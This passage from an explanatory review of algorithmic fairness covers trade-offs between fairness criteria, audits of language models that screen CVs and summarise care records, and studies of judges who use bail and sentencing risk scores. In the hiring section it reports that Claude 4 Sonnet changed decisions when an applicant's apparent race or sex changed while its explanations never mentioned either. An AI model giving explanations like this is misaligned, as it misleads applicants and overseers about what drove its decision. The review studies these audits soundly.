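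One reply is that human officials are often biased and inaccurate, and that a more accurate algorithm might supply the expertise an agency needs. This reply is stronger against Calo and Citron than against Eggert, whose objection would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes.

Having a person in the process is also not enough, because a human decision-maker can respond to what the rules failed to anticipate only if the institution allows it. Narayanan describes a former Facebook moderator who saw a photograph of a white family with a Black child, captioned to imply that the child was a pet. The moderator recognized the post as racist but could not persuade a manager to remove it, apparently because the rules did not cover an insult made by combining a picture with a caption.

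## Experiments on data: how large the conflicts are

A court might accept error rates that differ by two percentage points between groups but not by twenty. The theorems show that some gaps must remain when base rates differ, but the size of those gaps depends on the facts of each case. To measure it, researchers build models from records with known outcomes and adjust the models to meet one or more criteria.

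### How much a tolerance allows

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) let the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value (PPV) each differ between two groups by up to a chosen tolerance, instead of requiring exact equality. They then used a computer to count the combinations of whole-number percentages that satisfied Chouldechova's equation. With no tolerance, they found combinations only where the base rates were equal. Over all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and the most when both were near 50 percent.

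They also derived a formula for the trio with overall accuracy in place of the PPV. If the base rates differ by *d* and the tolerance is *γ*, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that qualify is 4*γ*/*d* − 4*γ*²/*d*². This is 75 percent for a gap of 20 points and a tolerance of 5. But this trio is a poor guide to the conflict, because all three measures can be exactly equal across groups whatever the base rates are. For example, a system that wrongly flags 20 percent of people without the outcome and misses 20 percent of people with it is right 80 percent of the time in every group.

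A combination of rates that is mathematically possible may not be achievable in any real population, so Bell and colleagues also used five data sets: Ukrainian exam results, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi patients and American census respondents. These gave 32 pairings of an outcome with a way of dividing people into groups. For each pairing, a program searched for a set of people to select, with no more than 70 percent of the selections correct. Each of the three rates had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the rate in a reference group. The program found such a set for every share of people it had to select in 15 pairings, for only some shares in 14, and for none in 3.

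The base rates differed by less than 12 points in all 15 of the easy cases, but the gap in points did not by itself determine how severe the conflict was. In one Ukrainian exam, 4 percent of female and 11 percent of male candidates had the outcome being predicted, and the program found no acceptable selection. For long commutes in the census data, the base rates of four racial groups ranged from 49 to 69 percent, yet the program could select up to 55 percent of people. Chouldechova's equation helps to explain this, because it depends on the odds of the outcome in each group. The highest odds were 2.7 times the lowest in the exam and 2.4 times the lowest in the commuting data.

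These results are weaker than they look. The program was given everyone's outcome in advance, so it proved that an acceptable selection exists, not that a model could find it. The margin is also wide. Chouldechova's version of COMPAS with equal errors would have passed the PPV test, because its PPVs of 59 and 69 percent differ by a factor of only 1.17.

The test is also lenient when few people are selected. In the Bangladeshi data, 90 percent of the women and 45 percent of the men had the diabetes diagnosis being predicted, yet the program found acceptable selections of 5 to 10 percent of patients. Selecting 5 percent of patients, with 70 percent of selections correct, finds about 6 percent of those who are ill. If such a selection found 4 percent of ill women and 8 percent of ill men, the false negative rates would be nearly equal, at 96 and 92 percent, although ill men would be twice as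 likely to be found.

### Four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) avoided this problem in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* by comparing the true positive rate, which is the share of people with the outcome whom a programme reaches. They had worked with public agencies on three of the programmes below, and built the fourth from the public records of DonorsChoose, a charity that raises money for classrooms.

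| Programme | Outcome predicted | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| Help for pupils, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 25% | 10,000 | Age relative to school grade |
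| Help for classroom appeals, DonorsChoose | Appeal not fully funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

In each programme, the most accurate models had a much higher true positive rate for one group than for another. In Kansas, the rate was about 50 percent higher for white people than for others. Rodolfa and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each group so that the true positive rates matched and the number of places stayed the same. They chose the thresholds using records from one period and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to. The disparities shrank greatly, and the share of places that went to people with the outcome changed by no more than one percentage point.

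They suggest that the loss was small because the programmes had few places. Near the top of a ranking, people just above and just below the threshold have similar and fairly high risks. Suppose an outreach programme with 500 places moves 40 of them from people with a 50 percent risk to people in another group with a 45 percent risk. It then reaches two fewer people who will be jailed, a loss of 0.4 percentage points. The loss would be larger if the records predicted risk much less accurately for one group, because the programme would have to go further down that group's ranking.

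Rodolfa and colleagues also tried a more elaborate approach, choosing the best model for each group separately. It did no better, and it worked less well for Hispanic people, who made up about 11 percent of the Kansas records. With so few cases, a model can look accurate by chance and then perform worse on new people.

The experiment measured the loss from meeting one criterion, not whether several can hold together. If the overall error stayed the same, the accounting identity implies that equalizing the true positive rates changed the groups' false positive rates or predictive values. The paper reports neither. The findings also concern decisions about who gets help, whereas the 2017 bail estimate, which found a larger loss, concerned a court that jailed 30 percent of defendants.

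### Thresholds against more elaborate methods

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the oldest and simplest way to equalize error rates, and hundreds of papers have proposed improvements on it. Some methods alter the records before training a model, and others alter the training itself. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested the methods they could and found none better than separate thresholds.

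Cruz and Hardt identified two faults in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually required the threshold method to equalize error rates exactly, while allowing other methods a small gap. They also often compared methods built on models of different quality, so a new method could look better just because its underlying model predicted better. To fix the first fault, Cruz and Hardt wrote a procedure that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. To fix the second, they took each model that a fairness method had produced and chose the thresholds that made it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how good the model's underlying scores were.

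In "Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" (2024), André Cruz and Moritz Hardt trained 1,000 models in each of 11 evaluations, using American census and health-survey data. They took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, which resets a model's thresholds to maximize accuracy without a fairness constraint, and then adjusted only its thresholds. For every permitted gap in error rates between groups, the result matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of statistical error. Hardt and colleagues had proved in 2016 that the threshold method is nearly optimal when the scores are nearly optimal, and standard algorithms probably produce such scores on tabular data of this kind.

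On three of the five census tasks, the best scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. In these cases, the fairness methods helped by improving the predictions. One of the strongest methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary algorithm, and Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may explain some of its gains. They studied only equalized odds and did not test images or text. The threshold method also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, which the law may forbid.

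*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) shows that even the best available method may achieve little. The study applied adjustments after training in eight evaluations from different fields. For one model of student performance, enforcing equalized odds reduced the gap in error rates by 64 percent, but enforcing demographic parity reduced the gap in selection rates by only 9 percent. For a model built on health-survey data, the reductions were 12 and 81 percent, respectively.

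The same study found that very small groups can distort these measurements. It measured unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups, however small. For one model of the COMPAS data, the gap in error rates was 100 percentage points, the largest possible. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data reduced the gap to about 30 points, although those groups contained only 8 of the 1,235 people tested. If only one member of a group was not rearrested and the model flags that person, the group's false positive rate is 100 percent.

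Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that comparing such figures with a fixed limit produces false alarms in small groups and can miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that are adapted to each group's size and show when there are too few people to reach any conclusion.

### When reducing one gap enlarges another

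Elzayn and Goldin tested their identity on four data sets, including COMPAS, with nine fairness methods from two widely used software packages. Methods that reduced one kind of gap, in calibration or in balance, tended to increase the other. They also tended to make predictions less accurate, so the total grew. Elzayn and Goldin also trained models with a penalty for unequal average scores among people with the same outcome. As they raised the penalty, the groups' average scores converged and calibration worsened.

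When the penalty covered only people with the outcome, its side effects on people without the outcome varied with the data. It brought their scores closer together in some data sets, but in the COMPAS data it pushed them so far that the gap reversed direction. Giving a model more information about each person was more reliable because the total fell fairly steadily, although its division between calibration and balance shifted.

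*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found a similar dependence on the data in scenarios where a platform predicts which users will click. When men and women had the same distribution of click probabilities, enforcing any one criterion satisfied the others with no additional trade-off. When base rates differed, enforcing demographic parity greatly reduced predictive parity, while enforcing equal true positive rates involved only a small trade-off and hardly affected the other criteria.

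*Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2025) lets a decision-maker choose how to divide the violations among calibration and the two balance conditions by giving each a weight. The method first calculates how each group's scores would be distributed if each condition held alone. It then finds a distribution between these three, closest to the one with the most weight, and moves the original scores to it while changing them as little as possible.

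In an artificial lending example, about 84 percent of the advantaged group and 16 percent of the disadvantaged group were creditworthy, and the original score exaggerated this difference. Using that score, the lender rejected 99 percent of creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group. Giving the three conditions equal weight reduced this to 45 percent and raised overall accuracy from 85 to 88 percent. Accuracy could rise because the original score was badly distorted. Even with equal weights, the lender rejected only 3 percent of creditworthy people in the advantaged group, and it accepted 56 percent of that group's bad borrowers, compared with 6 percent of bad borrowers in the disadvantaged group.

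On the COMPAS data, the method changed almost nothing, because only a few people with scores of 4 or 5 moved across the threshold. Zehlike and colleagues concluded that it would be better to abandon the model than to turn "random guessing into fair random guessing". This is too harsh for the scores as a whole. Zehlike and colleagues judged accuracy partly as if a score of 8 meant an 80 percent risk, but COMPAS scores only rank people, and they do so better than chance. The criticism fits the middle scores better, where predictions were right little more often than a coin toss.

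### Why the results differ

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because the experiments used different tolerances, base rates, levels of accuracy and shares of people selected. Chouldechova's equation shows how much each matters. In the table below, a system has the same PPV in groups A and B and flags the same share of the people in each who are later arrested, so the conflict appears only in the false positive rates.

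| Base rates in A and B | PPV | Future arrests caught | False positive rate in A | False positive rate in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 50% and 45% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 16.4% | 3.6 points |
| 50% and 20% | 94% | 80% | 5.1% | 1.3% | 3.8 points |
| 50% and 20% | 80% | 16% | 4% | 1% | 3 points |

In the first system, the difference between A and B exceeds a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Closer base rates, better predictions or a much shorter list of flagged people would each bring it within the tolerance. However, in the last two rows a harmless person in A is still about four times as likely to be flagged as one in B. A regulator would therefore accept both of those systems if it compared percentage points, but reject them if it compared ratios.

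Rodolfa and colleagues found small losses with short lists. Bell and colleagues found many acceptable selections when the tolerance was wide and most base rate gaps were modest. In Zehlike and colleagues' lending example, the base rates differed by 68 points, and no weighting could have made the groups' errors similar without far better predictions. Elzayn and Goldin allowed no tolerance and counted every gap, so they recorded trade-offs that the other studies would have treated as negligible or not measured.

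### A few old data sets

Many of these experiments reuse the same datasets. Elzayn and Goldin used COMPAS, the Adult census file, a file of German borrowers and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. The German file has only 1,000 people, dates from 1973 to 1975 and does not reliably record borrowers' sex. Cruz and Hardt refused to use it. They also rejected COMPAS because other researchers had found measurement errors in it, and information about the outcome had leaked into the data used to predict that outcome.

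Their own census files are much larger, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, but the tasks include predicting whether someone has a job or a long commute, which are not predictions that banks or courts base decisions on. A method that does well on such tasks may do worse where applicants adapt to the rules, officials override the scores, or the institution's past decisions determine which outcomes it sees.

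### Errors in the recorded outcomes

Suppose 70 percent of a lender's applicants in each of two groups would repay. The lender accepts everyone in the first group but only the best-documented third of the second, and 90 percent of that third repay. The lender has no outcomes for the people it rejected, so it records base rates of 70 and 90 percent. Researchers experimenting on those records would find a conflict between fairness criteria that does not exist among the applicants.

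Uneven policing can have the same effect. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 300 in each group commit a crime within two years. Police arrest 80 percent of the offenders in A but 40 percent in B, and they arrest nobody else. One system flags exactly the people who will commit a crime, and another flags exactly those who will be arrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 30% | 30% |
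| Recorded base rate | 24% | 12% |
| **Flagging everyone who will commit a crime** | | |
| PPV according to arrest records | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate according to arrest records | 7.9% | 20.5% |
| **Flagging everyone who will be arrested** | | |
| PPV according to arrest records | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate according to arrest records | 0% | 0% |
| Share of actual offenders flagged | 80% | 40% |

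The first system makes no mistakes and treats the groups identically, but an auditor with only the arrest records would conclude that it is unfair to B. The second would pass both predictive parity and equalized odds on those records, although it flags offenders in A at twice the rate of offenders in B. Uneven recording can also hide a real difference between the groups. If 150 people in A and 300 in B committed crimes, the same policing would produce 120 arrests in each group.

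More data of the same kind would not reveal the error, because every new record would contain it. The public programmes have the same problem. A jail booking reflects police activity as well as a person's need for mental health care, and a housing violation enters the records only if an inspector finds it. There was a related error in a US health-care algorithm that used medical spending as a measure of illness.

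Zehlike and colleagues point out that any check on a system's quality needs some information about true outcomes, however hard that is to collect. Agencies can sometimes collect it, as in San Jose, where a four-month field trial in 2017 confirmed the housing model's accuracy. A bail court would find this much harder, because it would have to release some of the people it would otherwise jail to learn whether they reoffend.

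## Tests of language models that assess people

Experiments on bail, lending and school records compare a system's predictions with known outcomes. This comparison is often impossible for general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A recruiter can paste in a CV and ask whether to interview the applicant, and a social worker can ask for a summary of a case file. The answer may be a yes, a ranking or a paragraph, but often nobody has specified which outcome it predicts or what threshold separates a yes from a no. Without a specified outcome, nobody can build the two-by-two table needed to calculate the false positive rates and positive predictive values that some fairness criteria equalize.

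### Why the standard criteria are hard to apply

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no general-purpose language model can meet the usual fairness criteria across everything people use it for. Developers cannot hide protected characteristics from such a model. A lender can delete the column that records applicants' sex, but information about people's sex appears throughout the text a language model learns from, and these models can guess personal characteristics from people's Reddit profiles.

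Error rates are also measured on a particular population, such as the defendants in one county. A model that people everywhere use for loans, emails and medical questions has no such population, and whether it should consider a personal characteristic depends on the use. Gender should not affect a loan, but a doctor may need the model to take pregnancy into account.

Companies also chain models together, and the combined system can be unfair even when each model is fair on its own. Suppose two screening models each pass half of the men and half of the women who apply. If they pass the same men but entirely different women, half of the men get through both screens and none of the women do.

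Despite its title, the paper contains no new theorem, and Anthis and colleagues write in its limitations section that their claims were "not developed mathematically". They rely on existing proofs. Besides the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues, they cite Lechner and colleagues (2021), who showed that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population it might be used on, and Dwork and Ilvento (2019), who showed that combining fair systems can produce an unfair one. The paper's other claims are argued rather than proved, including the claim that developers cannot correct a model for one task without spoiling it for others, which better methods could overturn. Anthis and colleagues also write that real systems cannot satisfy several group criteria at once even approximately. This is too strong, because Bell and colleagues found many acceptable combinations where base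 rates were close.

The argument works best against certifying a model as fair for every use. An employer can still test one model on one job, and Anthis and colleagues recommend such tests.

### The paired test

Most researchers take one CV, make copies that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, and check whether the model's answer changes. This method needs no data on outcomes. Economists had already sent such pairs of fictitious applications to employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that applications with White-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

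Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the test on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real American job postings, made four pairs of applicants for each, and asked every model whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. For GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, the answer was yes only for the White name in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only for the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names.

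The gap between groups understates how often a name changes a model's answer, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, favoured Black names by 3 points, but it answered differently for the two names in 15 percent of pairs.

A paired test is less demanding than counterfactual fairness because it changes the name on the CV but not the applicant's schooling or career. It also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that ignores names will pass even if it assesses one group's CVs much less accurately than another's.

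### Which applicants the models favour

An early experiment found that three embedding models strongly favoured White and male names. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe this 2024 study in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers instead of answering questions, and the closer a CV's numbers were to those of a job description, the higher it ranked. The researchers combined 554 CVs with 80 names, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and looked at which CVs reached the top 10 percent. White names did significantly better in 85 percent of the tests and Black names in 9 percent. Men's names did better in 14 of 27 tests and women's in 3. Black men's names never did better than White men's.

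The 85 percent is a share of tests, not of applicants, so it measures how consistently White names came out ahead but not the size of their advantage. To reflect the American population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about five and a half times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. Some of the effect may therefore come from the Black men's names being rarer.

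By contrast, models that answer questions have mostly favoured women. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten such models were biased against men in at least one industry. In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured White names and the only one that favoured men. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The comparison with older models rests on GPT-3.5 alone, but the newer models come from eight companies. One of the latest, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap on race or gender.

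Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found a slight preference for women and non-White candidates. They suspect that it comes from post-training, when developers try to correct a model's biases, but they did not establish this. In an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious CVs, summarized in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Separate averages for race and sex could hide this result.

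By contrast, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) found that models suggested higher salaries for men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five models, most of them older, what the applicant should earn. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent.

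Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable preference between groups. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For hiring, the data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study, but they were not precise enough to do so for lending or emergency care.

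### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies asked the models to do. Gao and colleagues asked about interviews and found that a DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.1 points, while Keita and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model they tested estimated higher salaries for men. Estimating a salary may lead a model to reproduce the pay gap in the labour market, whereas deciding whether to interview an applicant looks more like the discrimination that developers train models to avoid. Neither study tested this explanation.

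The CVs differed in more than the name. Keita and colleagues described male applicants with phrases such as "technical lead" and female applicants with phrases such as "people manager", because real CVs and references often differ in this way. They then used 300 CVs to separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the applicant's name, title and pronouns. With identical descriptions, making these male raised the estimate in three of four models instructed to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four instructed to act as a senior expert with fairness training. Where this effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap. The descriptions accounted for the rest, and an employer might reasonably consider some of them relevant to pay.

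Adding context to a prompt can create a gap between groups that a simpler test does not find. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with short prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details about Meta, one model's preference for Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps persisted after the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

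Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either. An applicant who received such an explanation could not tell from it that apparent race or sex had affected the decision.

The design of a test can distort its results. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. The models did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they usually described both exercises as tests of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore had to spread the names across applications of varying quality to learn anything from the rankings. In this version, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any they found for race. A change in the instructions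 also seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but this was because the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. The effect almost vanished when the applications were matched.

In recent models, changing only the applicant's name usually produces small gaps, more often in favour of women and Black applicants than against them. This is weak evidence about a particular employer's system, because the employer's own prompt may produce a larger or different gap.

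### Summaries of case files

A language model can also influence a decision without making one. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took 617 records of older people's care needs from a London council and made a male and a female version of each. Four models then summarized both versions at six lengths.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. Google's Gemma used about 5 percent more words about physical health for men (15,065 against 14,391), and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". The models almost never invented a diagnosis, so the difference came mainly from what Gemma left out. A council that allocates care by need might give such a woman less care, although Rickman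 did not test what care managers do with the summaries.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examines nearly a million CV summaries written by four models. The facts stayed largely stable when the candidate's name changed, but evaluative language varied, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulation where another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, this variation made the decisions less stable in both directions. An audit that measures only the average gap could miss this.

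### Identical treatment and relevant differences

A paired test counts any response to group membership as a fault. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, object that fairness sometimes requires a model to distinguish between groups. For example, a synagogue in the United States may restrict its search for a director to Reform Jews, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier sets of fairness tests and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring such differences.

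They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, 1,000 questions call for distinguishing between two groups and 1,000 call for treating them alike. They score a model on two measures:

- Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers, divided by that number plus the number of times the model wrongly distinguishes between groups in the other 1,000.

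A model that picks the right group 600 times and wrongly distinguishes 200 times scores 0.60 on the first measure and 0.75 (600/800) on the second.

Of ten models, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b did best on two popular older tests, scoring nearly perfectly, but they rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually made their difference awareness worse. After such instructions, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation said that neither sex was.

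Later models can still fail to distinguish between groups when they should. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports scores for GPT-5.5 under 22 variations of the prompt. On questions about which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful, its difference awareness ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, while its contextual awareness stayed above 0.95. The model seldom distinguished between groups, but when it did, the question almost always called for it.

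Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think that models can recognize the differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a situation called for different treatment before answering the question. This method gave the highest difference awareness scores in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. The result is limited evidence for their explanation, because a model can also raise its score by distinguishing between people more often, whether or not the situation calls for it. Wang and colleagues found that prompts encouraging models to notice differences had this effect and lowered contextual awareness.

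Some of the answers scored as correct are also contested. One set of questions asks whether more effort should be made to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, and an opponent of affirmative action would reject the scoring. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the question sets that match their own values.

The two approaches conflict less when the task is specific. An employer could use information about underrepresentation to decide where to advertise, and still require a model to ignore race when it compares applications. Medical and care decisions are harder to divide in this way. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because changing the person's sex would have changed the case. A good summary of such records might have to treat sex as relevant.

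### What paired tests miss

Text can still indicate a person's group after names are removed. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous CVs, and models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews other studies, which found that models respond to dialect and that the prose of a CV without a name can reveal a person's group. Names are also imprecise signals of race because they suggest education, income and citizenship too.

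A paired test that changes only the name on a CV can miss disparities that arise because real applicants differ in other ways. Suppose a model marks down every applicant with an employment gap, and 30 percent of the women who apply have one, compared with 10 percent of the men. The model would pass the test because changing the name would not change the CV's score, but it would mark down three times as large a share of women as of men. Whether that is unfair depends partly on whether the gaps predict poor work, which a paired test cannot establish.

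Researchers could instead compare a model's decisions with expert judgments, but experts do not always agree. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of fictitious cases for testing models, expert agreement on the right decision was 92 percent for loans and 88 percent for job applications, but only 67 percent for emergency patients. One clinician objected that emergency staff decide which patients to treat first, not which to turn away.

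The test also does not cover the employer's final choice. In a University of Washington study, 528 people selected job candidates with simulated AI systems. Their choices showed little racial bias when they worked without recommendations, but when the recommendations were biased, their choices followed that bias.

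## Studies of officials who use scores and of public opinion

Decisions based on a score can treat two groups differently even when the score treats them alike, because officials choose when to follow it. Suppose two judges are both advised to release low-risk defendants without money bail. One follows the advice 80 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, and neither considers race. If the first judge hears the cases of 90 percent of the white defendants but only half of the Black defendants, and the second judge hears the rest, 76 percent of low-risk white defendants and 60 percent of low-risk Black defendants will go free without paying.

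### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Starting in March 2011, court officers in Kentucky scored defendants from 0 to 24 with a checklist, reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. The officer phoned a judge, who could learn whether the risk was low, moderate or high and set bail within minutes. From June 2011, state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90 percent of cases. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

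The law did not change how officers calculated the scores, so Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could study the advice separately from the prediction. In about 142,000 cases, Albright compared how bail decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants and for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. The recommendation raised the share of defendants released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants, from about 30 percent in both groups. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because more Black defendants scored as high risk.

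Most of the racial difference in the law's effect arose between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded 4.1 points less. An auditor who examined one courtroom at a time could therefore find little wrong, even though Black defendants across the state gained about half as much as white defendants.

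Albright's 2025 revision of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* suggests that judges responded to recommendations, even though they already had access to the risk level, because a recommendation let them share blame with the legislature. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can tell whether a person in jail would have committed a crime if released. In support, Albright found that the rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent, among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors and whom any judge would recognize as low risk.

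The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not done before. After accounting for this, Albright estimates that the advice alone made lenient bail 30 to 40 percent more common for defendants just below the high-risk threshold. That fits the theory about blame, but judges may also have deferred to the legislature's view of when bail is justified, and the data do not distinguish between the two explanations.

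### Sentencing in Virginia and a laboratory test

Virginia gave judges a risk score at felony sentencing and told them explicitly that it was meant to lower the prison population. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other aims besides preventing crime. A judge might be lenient with young defendants because they seem less to blame, although youth usually raises the predicted risk. Stevenson and Doleac's working paper reports that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but incarceration did not fall overall and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. A summary of the findings by HDSI (2021),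 a data science institute at Harvard, for a talk by Stevenson mentions racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it.

The effect of risk scores on judges' decisions can fade quickly. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced the scores overnight. Release without payment rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither change lasted more than two months.

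Court records rarely show how an official reached a decision, so Green and Chen studied the question with an experiment. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked online workers to predict the behaviour of real defendants, with or without a risk score. Those who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants. The workers were not judges, and their predictions did not affect the defendants. But the racial pattern resembles the one in Kentucky, although here it arose from how individuals responded to the score rather than from differences between courtrooms.

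### Randomized trials of a bail score

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or sex. A local formula then turns the ratings into a bail recommendation. Dane County, Wisconsin, adopted the PSA partly out of concern about racial disparities, and tested it from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, which, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), made it essentially random whether the judge received the PSA. The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest in every case.

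Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it. The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the breakdown, in which "release" means release on a signature, without a cash deposit:

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
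|---|---|---|
| Both for release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both for cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA for cash bail, judge for release | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA for release, judge for cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Adding the rows shows that judges required cash in about 25 percent of cases with or without the score, so the score changed who had to pay but not how many people did.

It is hard to tell whether these decisions were any better, because once a judge demands cash, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released without it. Randomization solves part of this problem. Suppose 70 percent of defendants would commit no crime if released on a signature. Nobody knows the real figure, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves of the trial. If 50 percent of defendants are released on a signature and commit no crime without the score, and 53 percent with it, then the score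 has cut the share who face bail unnecessarily from 20 to 17 percent. Researchers can therefore measure the change in false positives without knowing which defendants they are.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the PSA did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to judges, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have reoffended. A large language model also did worse than the judges. The researchers used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method.

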